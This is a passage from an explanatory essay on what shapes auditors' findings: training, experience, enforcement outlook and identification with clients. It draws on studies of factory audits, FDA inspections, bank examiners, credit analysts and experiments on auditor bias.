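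The results for training and returning auditors are less robust. Neither effect was statistically significant when the researchers left out single-auditor audits or when they left out each factory's first audit. Smaller samples make significance harder to reach, but the estimates also fell by about a third or more. Seven extra courses were associated with about 9% more violations in each of these smaller samples, compared with 16% in the full sample. The first audits may explain part of the fall, since some might have been assessments of factories that buyers had not yet engaged. Once the first audits were excluded, however, auditors did find significantly more violations on unannounced visits, by about 8%.

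Training therefore probably raises the number of violations that auditors record, but the estimated increase of 16% for seven courses may be too high. Short and colleagues call for randomised field experiments, which would resolve the assignment problem. An audit company could give a new course to a random half of its auditors and compare the two groups. The company would still need repeat audits to check whether the extra violations were real.

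### Courses for drug-plant investigators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories that make medicines, in the United States and abroad. Its investigators work for the government, so the plants do not choose or pay them. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft paper by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, examined 14,162 inspections by 783 investigators at 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003. The outcome it measured was whether an inspection ended in the FDA's most serious category, in which the agency recommends action such as a recall, a warning letter or a seizure. It did not count violations.

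The trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing had reported the project's first findings as showing that investigators with more training found more violations. The draft has a more complicated result. Of the five courses that the FDA considered most important, three had a noticeable effect:

- Investigators who had taken a course on industrial sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach a serious finding.
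- Those who had taken a course on the manufacture of active ingredients were about 33 points less likely to do so.
- Those who had taken a course on inspections before a drug's approval were about 22 points less likely, although the evidence for this was weaker.

Investigators may have had fewer findings after the second and third courses because they had learned which unusual processes are safe, not because they had become less accurate. Making an active ingredient involves complex chemistry, and an investigator who does not understand a process may object to it when nothing is wrong. If this explanation is right, the training reduced false alarms. But it could also have taught investigators to accept the industry's view of what is normal, and the inspection outcomes do not show which explanation is correct.

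The model includes a separate baseline for each of the busiest investigators, so the result should not come from a naturally strict person taking the sterilisation course. One version also includes baselines for the most often inspected plants. However, the draft describes no control for the calendar year. Investigators can only go from untrained to trained over time, so a change in FDA policy during those 14 years could look like an effect of a course.

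An investigator who had carried out ten inspections in the previous 12 months was about 20 percentage points more likely to reach a serious finding than one who had carried out five. For an investigator who had carried out fifteen, the difference from five was 24 points. Inspections from the year before that did not have the same effect, and Macher and colleagues suggest that this is because investigators forget what they have learned. The benefit of recent practice is compatible with Ibanez and Toffel's finding that inspectors cite fewer violations with each visit in a day, since a year of practice can build a skill that is harder to use late in a long day.

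A long career may have a different effect. Short and colleagues cite the published article *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) as evidence that more experienced government inspectors are less strict. Both results could be true, because an investigator with many inspections in the past year has fresh skills, while one with many years in the job may have become more selective about what to cite. A requirement for "ten years' experience" would favour investigators who may be more selective, without ensuring that their skills are fresh.

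Investigators' findings still differed after the draft's model accounted for plants and products. The strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to reach a serious finding. Chance usually exaggerates the most extreme of several hundred estimates, but about 18% of the investigators differed significantly from the average. Training and recent practice therefore explain only part of why investigators' findings differ.

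Such differences affect how plants behave. The FDA tries to vary which investigator visits a plant, so that none gets too close to its managers. Manufacturers and investigators told the researchers that this gives plants a reason to leave their processes alone. If a plant changes nothing, its managers can argue that the last investigator approved the same process, whereas a new investigator might object to an improvement. Rotation therefore discourages improvements less when investigators have the same training and reach similar conclusions. Two of the researchers had estimated in earlier work that the industry could save $50 billion a year or more if manufacturers were less cautious.

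### Ability, task training and knowledge of the industry

The FDA's courses had opposite effects, which shows why "competence" is too broad a term for deciding whom to hire or what to teach. At least three things contribute to competence.

**General ability** is the capacity to reason from incomplete evidence, for example to see that a worker's account and a time card cannot both be true. **Task knowledge** is knowing how to do a particular audit task, such as using production logs to determine how long people really worked. **Industry knowledge** is knowing what is normal and what is dangerous in a given trade. PwC's auditors needed it to recognise the benzene.

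An auditor can be strong in general ability, task knowledge or industry knowledge and weak in another. For example, a clever auditor who has never heard of benzene will miss it, and a chemist who has never examined a payroll may accept a false one. A firm gets general ability mainly through hiring. It can teach task knowledge through a course and supervised practice, but industry knowledge often requires time in the industry or a specialist on the team.

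Accounting researchers have studied these differences with tasks they could score, which avoids the main weakness of violation counts. *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* (Bonner and Lewis, 1990) compared auditors' performance on audit tasks with measures of their knowledge and ability and a simple measure of general audit experience. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and innate ability explained the differences in performance better than experience did, so years in the profession are a rough substitute for knowledge that an employer could test directly.

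This research has the opposite limits to the factory study. A scored task can show whether an auditor correctly interprets evidence chosen for them, but not whether they would have asked for the right file or reported the problem to a client who disagreed.

Experience may help mainly by giving auditors the chance to acquire knowledge. *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge* (1992) gives this as a plausible reason why earlier studies did not consistently find that experienced auditors performed better. Two auditors with five years' experience may have learned very different things, depending on their clients and whether anyone told them about their mistakes.

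What auditors learn from experience may also depend on what they already know. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997), in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, start from earlier research showing that new auditors lack the basic categories of their field. These include the transaction cycle, which is the series of steps a sale or purchase goes through, and the audit objective, which is what a test is supposed to establish. Suppose a new auditor finds a sale that was recorded in December but shipped in January. They may never look for this error elsewhere if they remember it as one warehouse's mistake, but they will know what to check at the next client if they remember it as a sale recorded in the wrong period. On this argument, firms should teach the categories before sending auditors out to gain experience.

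Official inspections of financial audits provide only limited evidence on whether these findings hold outside the laboratory. Inspectors reopen the files of completed audits and judge whether the auditors had gathered enough evidence for their opinion. They often choose files that look risky, so the share found deficient is likely to be higher than it would be among all audits, and it can change when inspectors change how they choose. Even when an audit is deficient, the company's accounts may be correct.

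Buyers of factory audits seldom ask about any of these kinds of competence. Short and colleagues interviewed managers at companies that hire auditors and found that they chose the audit firm carefully but mostly let it decide whom to send. Managers at several audit firms said they assigned auditors mainly by availability, language, minimum training and sometimes experience of the industry. Clients could influence the choice, but very few tried. Several of these managers also saw an advantage in sending the same auditor back to a factory, because someone who knew the site and its staff could finish sooner and at lower cost.

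## How auditors' outlook shapes their findings

Two auditors with the same training can see the same thing and reach different conclusions. Suppose they find a fire exit locked at nine in the morning. The manager apologises, unlocks it and explains that the guard with the key arrived late. Both auditors know the exit should be open during working hours. One records a violation because a fire could have started at half past eight, while the other accepts the explanation and records nothing.

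Auditors differ in outlook, meaning their settled assumptions about what matters, what counts as evidence and how far to trust managers. Outlook is distinct from identification with management, because an auditor can believe that most managers are honest without identifying with any of them.

An assumption about managers' good faith can change the result even when both auditors reason correctly. Imagine that an auditor finds a stack of nearly identical time cards, and that such cards are four times as likely in a factory that falsifies its hours as in an honest one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives:

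odds of falsification after seeing the cards = odds before × 4

Suppose two auditors examine the same time cards and find a pattern that is four times as likely at a factory that falsifies its hours as at one that doesn't. An auditor who believes that one factory in ten falsifies its hours would then put the probability of falsification at about 31%. A colleague who believes that half of all factories do so would put it at 80%. If both report falsification only when they think it more likely than not, only the colleague reports it, even if they are equally skilled at reading time cards. Which auditor is right more often depends on how common falsification is among the factories they visit.

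Outlook also affects which evidence auditors examine. At 31%, the first auditor may decide that the cards don't justify spending an afternoon on the production logs, and so miss the evidence that would have corrected the assumption.

### By the book, or the benefit of the doubt

In *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American regulation, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described two styles of enforcement. Some inspectors go by the book and cite every violation. Others use their judgment, overlook minor breaches and give a manager who seems to be trying the benefit of the doubt. Bardach and Kagan criticised the by-the-book style because no general rule fits every site. They argued that inspectors who enforce rules literally make some demands that protect nobody, and lose the cooperation of firms that would have complied willingly. But they thought a good inspector should still be tough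 with firms that abused the inspector's trust.

The main argument for strictness is that it catches more breaches, because a strict auditor doesn't have to guess which ones will prove dangerous or which managers are sincere. Strictness also makes reports easier to interpret. When auditors must record every locked exit, a report that lists none means the auditor found none. Otherwise, the reader can't tell whether the exits were open or the manager persuaded the auditor to excuse a locked one. Strictness can also deter violations, because a factory that expects an auditor to find and report them has more reason to correct them.

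The argument for discretion is based on auditors' limited time. At a site with ten violations, two of them dangerous, a strict auditor might spend the day documenting missing signs and late paperwork, and record eight violations, including only one of the dangerous ones. An auditor who ignores the paperwork might record four, including both dangerous ones. The second report is less complete but more useful to the people who work there.

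Discretion may also make managers willing to tell the auditor more. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, cite Bardach and Kagan among researchers who found that the threat of penalties can undermine a firm's motivation to cooperate. They also cite work suggesting that suppliers under punitive monitoring put more effort into hiding violations, using resources they could have spent correcting them.

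Much of this conflict arises because auditors decide whether a violation exists and how much it matters in a single step. An audit firm can separate these decisions by requiring auditors to record every violation they find and then grade its severity. The locked exit would then appear in both auditors' reports, and readers could see that one of them thought it minor. Time would still be limited, so someone would still have to decide what to examine first.

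### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision lets researchers compare how different auditors judge the same organisation. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered banks. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The federal examiner is the Federal Reserve for its member banks and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest.

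At the end of an inspection, examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and this rating affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance. The rating is called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

A simple comparison of banks under different regulators would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and may pick the regulator they expect to be easier on them. Under the rotation, the calendar largely determines whose turn it is. In simplified form, the model was:

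rating = bank constant + quarter constant + b × federal examiner + controls

The bank constant works like the factory constants in Short and colleagues' model, and the quarter constant removes changes that affect all banks together, such as a national recession. The April 2013 version of the paper covers examinations from 1996 to 2010 and finds that ratings were worse when federal examiners were in charge. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation of a bank's own ratings over time. The share of rating changes that came from federal examiners shows the same pattern:

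| Type of bank | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
| Other state banks | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State and federal examiners differed most on the management component, which probably leaves the most to the examiner's judgment.

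The rotation makes it unlikely that federal examiners happened to arrive when banks were in worse condition. Adding each bank's profitability, size and capital to the model left the results largely unchanged. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), which uses the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis, also reports a check that supports treating examiner assignment as nearly random. Some banks seem to have tidied their accounts before a federal visit, but this would make the measured gap smaller than the true one.

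Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination stay in the rotation, so the main results concern fairly healthy banks. In American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, Amit Seru, one of the researchers, says the results also hold when the data include banks rated 4 and 5.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between state and federal examiners comes from outlook. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient, relative to federal ones, where local unemployment was high. This may be because state examiners worry more that a downgrade will hurt local businesses, while federal examiners worry more about acting too late. But state agencies with less money and expertise were also more lenient, so part of the gap reflects competence. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that state examiners go easy on banks that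 might later employ them.

Some evidence also suggests that federal examiners were more accurate than state examiners. Banks failed more often in states whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts. Individual banks were also more likely to get into severe trouble later if the gap between their state and federal ratings was larger. Hard times in a state could cause both leniency and failures, which weakens the comparison between states. Still, if state examiners had been using local knowledge to correct federal false alarms, the banks they treated leniently should not have done worse.

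### Party affiliation and credit ratings

State and federal examiners work for agencies with different budgets and responsibilities. *Partisan Professionals* (Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of outlook by comparing credit rating analysts, who all do the same job of judging how likely a company is to repay its debts. These analysts forecast risk and do not check compliance, so they are only a rough substitute for auditors. But they are trained professionals who judge companies from evidence, and their political party is on record.

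For the May 2019 version of the paper, the researchers matched the names of analysts at Fitch, Moody's and S&P, the three main rating agencies, to voter registration records in New York City, New Jersey and Illinois. This gave them 557 analysts who rated 1,984 American companies between 2000 and 2018. About 39% were Democrats, 34% were Republicans and most of the rest had no party. In simplified form, the model was:

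change in rating = company-and-quarter constant + agency-and-quarter constant + party constant + b × mismatch + controls

"Mismatch" means that the analyst belongs to a different party from the president. Each constant removes a rival explanation:

- The company-and-quarter constant compares analysts who rated the same company at the same time. Without it, Republican analysts might seem gloomy under a Democratic president only because they cover more oil companies, whose prospects his policies had worsened.
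- The agency-and-quarter constant removes differences between the agencies' methods, even if those methods change over time.
- The party constant removes any permanent difference between the parties, for example if Republicans were always stricter.

This leaves the change in analysts' behaviour when the presidency passes from one party to the other. Mismatched analysts lowered ratings by 0.0134 notches more per quarter. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from BB to BB–. The difference is about 11% of the average quarterly change of 0.118 notches in either direction. Over a four-year presidency, it adds up to 0.21 notches, or roughly one extra notch down for every five companies.

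The 2016 election was a further test because few people expected the result and it came at a known date. Before the election, Democratic and Republican analysts changed their ratings of the same companies by about the same amount. In November, Democrats lowered theirs by nearly 0.02 notches more than Republicans did. Analysts are unlikely to have changed their party registration that month in response to the economy, so the timing is evidence against economic views driving party affiliation. The gap briefly reversed in early 2017, though not by a statistically significant amount, and Democrats still rated companies more harshly over the longer period to early 2018.

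Kempf and Tsoutsoura attribute the pattern to different beliefs about how a president's policies will affect the economy. They found no effect for companies whose business depends little on the economic cycle, which supports this explanation. The effect was stronger among analysts who voted often.

The effect is small compared with that of companies' own finances, and most ratings did not change in a given quarter. It shows that at least one party's analysts changed ratings for reasons other than the companies' condition, but not which party's analysts were more accurate. Still, the analysts' careers depended on their judgment, and a committee had to approve each rating. If a belief with no direct connection to a company can affect ratings despite those checks, an auditor's belief about managers' honesty, which bears directly on the evidence, might well have a larger effect. No comparable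 study of auditors' beliefs has established how large.

### Paperwork as evidence

Training can give auditors an outlook. Many auditors learn systems auditing, which examines an organisation's procedures, as TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP did. In a factory with dangerous noise, a systems auditor would ask for the hearing-protection policy, the training records, the latest noise measurements and the minutes of the meeting that reviewed them. An auditor assessing performance would measure the noise and check whether workers were wearing ear protection.

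In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's controls instead of the activity those controls govern. Organisations respond by producing whatever is easy to audit, so an audit can reassure the public without revealing much about the work.

Olivier Boiral, a management professor at Université Laval in Quebec, made a related criticism of certification under ISO's management standards. In *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012), he compared organisations seeking certificates with students who cram for an exam. The organisations update their documents shortly before the audit and neglect them afterwards. Boiral relied on interviews, which are good evidence that this happens but not of how often it does.

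An auditor can come to accept good paperwork as good performance without being lazy or dishonest. The standard requires a procedure, so the auditor must ask for one. Checking a complete file is quick, while observing the work takes longer and may give an ambiguous result. If nobody later tells the auditor that a well-documented factory was dangerous, each good file seems to confirm that files are reliable. The auditor becomes skilled at finding gaps in documents but may pass a noisy workshop because its noise records are in order.

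Defenders of systems auditing argue that direct inspection also misses things. An auditor who spends one day in a factory sees only that day's conditions, but a working system protects people on the other days too. A manager can fit a missing machine guard within an hour of the auditor finding the problem, but if the auditor finds that nobody is responsible for checking guards, correcting that could prevent the next ten cases.

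Research on Nike's suppliers supports the part of this defence about causes. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) found that monitoring alone produced limited results. Conditions improved more when Nike also worked on root causes, for example by helping suppliers schedule their work better. Poor scheduling can cause illegal overtime, so an auditor who checks only time cards would find the violation but not its cause. *Labor Standards and Work Organization in Two Mexican Garment Factories* (Locke and Romis, 2009) compared two suppliers that made similar products for Nike under the same code of conduct and appeared to have similar employment practices. An earlier article on the same comparison, *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain* in MIT Sloan Management Review, recommended that companies go beyond monitoring and help suppliers adopt new management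 systems.

These studies show that management systems can affect working conditions, but they don't show that auditors can judge a system from its documents. To judge a system, an auditor has to test whether it detects real problems. One way is to ask workers about recent injuries and check whether the accident log includes them. If three workers describe accidents that the log omits, the system has failed. This test takes more skill than reading the log and uses up some of the time that systems auditing is supposed to save.

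### Accurate findings and later improvement

An audit can also help a factory to improve, and the outlook that suits this purpose may not be the one that produces the most accurate report. Hugill and colleagues tested what predicts improvement with records from the same auditing company whose auditors' training Short and colleagues had studied. They used 8,677 audits of 4,940 suppliers, and compared each audit with the previous one at the same site:

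change = log[(violations now + 1) ÷ (violations at the previous audit + 1)]

A negative number means the auditors recorded fewer violations than last time. Adding 1 lets the formula handle audits with no violations. On average, the number of recorded violations fell from 7.2 to 5.6, or by 22%.

The researchers measured whether a buyer took a "cooperative approach" only by whether the supplier knew the date of the previous audit in advance. They reasoned that announcing an audit signals trust because the buyer takes the risk that the supplier will hide things. Managers and auditors told them in interviews that suppliers saw surprise visits as policing.

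Violations fell by 23% after announced audits and 19% after unannounced ones. They fell by about 25% when the best-trained auditor on the previous team had taken 12.7 courses, compared with 22% when that auditor had taken the average 6.9. This benefit of training appeared only after announced audits. Hugill and colleagues suggest that trained auditors can explain what causes a violation and how to correct it, and that managers listen more when they feel trusted.

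The result for announced audits calls for caution because buyers usually decided whether to announce an audit, and those that did may also have helped their suppliers in other ways. The result also became slightly weaker, and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level, when the researchers left out audits that followed the previous one unusually soon or late.

The other reason is that "improvement" here means a fall in recorded violations, which depends on how accurate both audits were. Suppose a factory has ten violations and corrects none. A well-trained auditor records eight, and the next auditor records six. The factory appears to have improved by a quarter because the first audit was more accurate. The researchers controlled for the second team's training and for the number of violations in the first audit, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. If two factories each have six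 recorded violations, the one that had the better auditor probably has fewer undiscovered ones, so its next count will tend to be lower even if nothing changes.

Training showed no effect after surprise visits, which is evidence against this explanation, since better detection should have raised the first count there too. But the explanation could still hold if training helps most in detecting what factories hide when they have notice. Announcing an audit probably causes the opposite error. If factories hid violations beforehand, the low first count would make later improvement harder to see.

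Strict examination can also lead to corrections. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks held more capital and reported more overdue loans after federal examinations than after state ones. The extra overdue loans made the banks look worse, but they probably reflected more honest reporting. Federal bank examiners have legal powers that a factory auditor lacks, which may be why they can obtain changes without much goodwill.

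*Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020), the published version of the factory study, found that announced audits led to greater improvement in health and safety but not in child labour. This is plausible, because a manager who doesn't know how to store a solvent safely can learn from an auditor, but a manager who employs children usually knows it already. A buyer could therefore announce visits intended to help with safety and use surprise visits to look for violations that managers have reason to hide.

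## How identification with a client affects judgment

Identification is an attachment to a particular client, whereas an auditor's outlook concerns managers in general. For example, an auditor who has checked the same family-owned wholesaler's accounts for eight years might know the founder's children, feel relieved when the business survives a recession, and feel insulted when a newspaper calls it badly run.

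According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, people's sense of who they are comes partly from the groups they belong to and how much they value belonging. Someone who identifies strongly with a group thinks in terms of "we", adopts its norms and tends to act as its typical members do. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) applies the theory to officials who supervise banks.

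People belong to several groups at once, and the group most on their mind has the most influence on what they think and do. Psychologists call that group the most salient. The wholesaler's auditor might think as an accountant while she reads the rules on bad debts, but as a member of the company while she has lunch with its founder.

People can identify with an organisation without formally joining it. Veltrop and de Haan cite a comparison between financial regulators and referees who favour the home team. In this comparison, the home crowd is the finance industry, whose people meet regulators daily and object immediately to decisions they dislike.

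### How researchers measure identification

The usual measure of identification is a questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992. It asks people how strongly they agree with statements about an organisation, for example that criticism of it feels like a personal insult. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) introduced a measure of how far auditors identify with a client. Similar statements about the profession measure professional identification.

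To measure objectivity, researchers often describe a dispute and ask what the auditor would do. *بررسی اثر رهبری دگرگون‌ساز صاحبکار بر قضاوت حسابرس*, an Iranian study of clients' leadership, used a dispute over a debt missing from the accounts. The auditor thinks the company should disclose the debt, and the client strongly disagrees. Accounting researchers say that an auditor who gives way in such a dispute "acquiesces".

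Both measures depend on what auditors are willing to admit. The profession expects auditors to be detached, so some may understate how attached they are to a client or how readily they give way to it.

### Possible effects at each step

Identification could make an audit less accurate when the auditor looks for problems, recognises them or reports them. Suppose a customer owes the wholesaler €400,000 and has not paid for seven months. The founder tells the auditor that the money will arrive next month.

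An auditor who identifies with a client may take the founder's word that a customer will pay the €400,000 it owes, and never ask for the letters between the two companies. If she does read them and finds a vague reply from the customer, she may interpret it as a delay when a stranger would see a refusal. If she concludes that the customer will probably never pay, she may mention this to the founder informally but leave the €400,000 in the accounts.

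She doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. In the first two cases she believes the accounts are right, and even in the third she may tell herself the founder deserves another month.

### Bribery, fear and familiarity

An auditor who identifies with the client may believe that an inaccurate report is accurate, whereas one who takes a bribe or hides a problem for fear of losing the client knows that the report is wrong.

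In real cases, it is hard to separate an auditor's wish for money, fear of losing income and sense of being on the client's side, as the Phar-Mor case shows. Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain, went bankrupt in 1992 after overstating its earnings by $985 million over three years. A jury found its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to investors for fraud. The investors argued that the partner in charge was eager for business after his firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing, and he had begun to sell services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. Critics also said he might have grown too close to management to stay sceptical.

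In an experiment on both pressure and attachment, Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio gave 144 German auditors a case in which a client was in merger talks. The case had two versions, according to Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma client satisfaction turns a discerning mind to mush*. In one, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the proposed corrections to the accounts in light of the talks. In the other, they asked the auditor outright to waive further corrections and tied the auditor's reappointment to a successful merger.

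Explicit pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, as did a greater affinity for managing client relationships, which the researchers measured with a separate scale. But Newswise reports that the pressure could backfire: auditors who felt that it compromised their self-image as independent professionals proposed larger corrections. Such a threat can remind auditors of their professional duties, whereas a friendly client does not. The experiment is only indirect evidence that identification with a client affects judgment, because affinity for managing relationships is not quite the same as identification.

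Auditors need some familiarity with a client because, as Bamber and Iyer point out, they can't plan an effective audit without understanding it. But an auditor can know a business thoroughly without identifying with the people who run it, and may even dislike them. In an account of influence on regulators summarised by ProMarket, the legal scholar James Kwak also treats group identification and social relationships as separate mechanisms. He adds a third, status, because regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they consider their superiors.

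Commitment to a client also differs from identification with it. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting* (2015), Herda and Lavelle distinguished auditors who feel at one with a client (identification) from those who feel responsible for serving it but regard it as separate from themselves (commitment). They found that identification was associated with lower objectivity and commitment with higher objectivity. A committed auditor might tell the wholesaler about the doubtful debt because the founder needs to know.

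If that result holds elsewhere, audit firms can protect objectivity without making their staff indifferent to clients. But the result comes mainly from audits of private companies, where the owners often run the business. In a listed company, the interests of managers and shareholders can differ.

### Surveys of practising auditors

Bamber and Iyer surveyed 252 practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to acquiesce to its preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified more with their profession were less likely to do so.

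Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, repeated the test in Sweden among auditors outside the four largest firms. They sent questionnaires to 600 auditors and received 141 complete replies (24%). On average, respondents had 17 years' experience and had served their largest client for ten years. Their identification with the client averaged 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.31 for identification with the profession.

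The auditors' client identification scores averaged below the midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.69. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the auditors scored above the midpoint.

The Swedish survey also gives some evidence on how carefully auditors look for problems. It asked about five kinds of careless work, including reviewing documents superficially and signing off a test too early. Auditors who identified more with their client were more likely both to accept its accounting and to do careless work, according to a Swedish summary of the results, *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?* (Öhman and Svanberg, 2015). Auditors reported doing careless work infrequently, with an average of 1.83 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (often). Superficial review was the most frequent kind, at 2.24.

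Auditors did not identify more with clients that mattered more to their business. If identification were only fear of losing income, they should have, so this is modest evidence that the questionnaire measures something other than dependence on fees.

A client's managers may also affect how objective the auditor is. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017), in *The relationship between transformational client leadership and auditor objectivity*, surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden. Transformational leaders inspire people to put a shared vision first. Auditors who saw this style in their client's leadership were less objective, and identification accounted for only part of the difference. An inspiring finance director might also persuade auditors who feel no attachment to the company, simply by arguing well.

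Veltrop and de Haan found a similar pattern among supervisors at two Dutch financial agencies. Supervisors who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the industry, and those who identified with it performed their tasks less well. A later study by Veltrop and colleagues, which combined an experiment with a survey of Dutch supervisors, found that identifying with the industry led to lenient supervision. These supervisors identified with an industry rather than a single client. But they work for the public and no bank can dismiss them, so the results make it less likely that payment by clients alone explains the findings about auditors.

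### Other explanations for the survey results

None of these surveys can show whether attachment or acquiescence came first, because they report only a correlation between the two. An auditor who gave way to a client last year may have come to feel closer to it in order to justify the decision. A third factor could also produce both. For example, a well-run company with honest managers earns its auditor's loyalty, and the auditor may accept its accounting because it is usually right, in which case acquiescence would not be an error.

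The same people reported both how strongly they identified with clients and how they would act. Someone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests would score high on both, even if the two were unrelated. Three-quarters of the Swedish auditors did not reply, so the sample may have left out the auditors most attached to their clients or the most careless ones.

Morse (2016) ran four experiments in *Bad Deeds for Good Friends*. The first compared pairs who knew each other well with pairs who did not, and people who felt close to someone were more likely to abandon neutrality to help that person. In the second, Morse induced the closeness herself and found the same effect, which is better evidence that closeness caused it.

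Morse also expected the effect to be stronger in people who define themselves through their close relationships. Only the first of the four studies supported this, so an audit firm would have little reason to screen recruits for that trait.

In *Engaged Onlooking*, Neville, Haslam and colleagues (2025) used a survey and an experiment to link outside observers' identification with a company to their willingness to condone its corruption. The observers were not auditors, but the link cannot be explained by a wish to protect fees, since they received none from the company.

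### The argument that bias is unconscious

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), the business scholars Max Bazerman and Kimberly Morgan and the economist George Loewenstein argued that bias usually enters while auditors interpret the evidence, without their noticing. Professional codes are based on the assumption that auditors first form an unbiased judgment and are then tempted to misreport it. On their account, honest auditors are as prone to this bias as dishonest ones. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that objectivity was "psychologically impossible" under the existing relationship between auditors and clients.

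In a series of experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, participants took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same documents and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did, although their predictions could not influence the judge.

The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They paid participants for accurate predictions and had them write an essay arguing the other side's case, but neither had a measurable effect. They also explained the bias and tested whether participants had understood it. Participants then expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves.

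When participants learned their side only after reading the documents, the bias shrank substantially and almost all the pairs settled quickly. This suggests that people who already have a side read the evidence in its favour. Reading the evidence corresponds to the recognising step of an audit.

Bazerman and colleagues listed several reasons why auditing should make the bias worse:

- The auditor knows the managers who would suffer from a bad report, but not the investors who would suffer from an undeserved good one.
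- A bad report has immediate costs, such as a lost friendship or contract, while the harm from a mistaken good report comes later.
- A client's finances often get worse gradually, so the auditor can get used to each small problem.
- Accounting rules are often vague enough to support the answer that suits the client.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

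### Testing the argument on auditors

The lawsuit experiments did not use auditors. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. In one case, a company buys an American football team for $200 million. The team regularly loses money and its debts exceed its assets by $12 million, but the company records $212 million as goodwill, an asset equal to the price paid minus the team's net worth.

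Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. None of the five cases had a clear answer under the rules. Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about 0.4 approvals in five cases, or a little over a third of a standard deviation.

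Auditors working for the company also suggested figures more favourable to it, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.081). The published test statistic would give a p-value just under 0.05, so one of the numbers must be a misprint. The averages and standard deviations fit the non-significant result better.

The auditors may have been unusually careful because they had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that closed after a court convicted it of obstructing justice, and because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, they may have been more careless than usual because a wrong answer would not lead to a lawsuit.

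The auditors in this experiment may also have answered as they thought somebody in the assigned role would, without believing the answer. And because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment can't show which group was more accurate, only that the employer affected the auditors' judgment.

A second experiment dealt better with both problems, although it used members of the public and students instead of auditors. It had 112 participants in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The groups negotiated the sale of a company that a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. Each agent advised their own side, then privately gave the experimenter a valuation. Agents earned an extra $3 if the valuation was within $3 million of the professors' figure.

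| Private valuations by agents | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' agents, average | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Sellers' agents, average | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that agents thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The last row is the sum of the two sides' estimates of how much their agents' roles had shifted their valuations, as reported by the agents themselves. Agents knew they were biased but badly underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were right.

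In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains and some the chance of future business. The kind of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. But the 56 agents were divided among three kinds of pay and two roles, with only about nine in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The third experiment varied how well agents knew the person they worked for. Some never met that person, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Valuations from agents who never met the person were on average $1.4 million off in that person's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Having a side was enough to bias the agents, and a short conversation did not clearly increase the bias. The experiment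 provides little evidence about the effect of a ten-year relationship.

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' private valuations may instead reflect a wish to stay consistent with the advice they had just given. An ordinary auditor doesn't begin by arguing the client's case, so the bias may be smaller in a normal audit than in these experiments. The experiments more closely resemble the situation of an auditor who has also sold the client advice.

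### Whether objectivity is impossible

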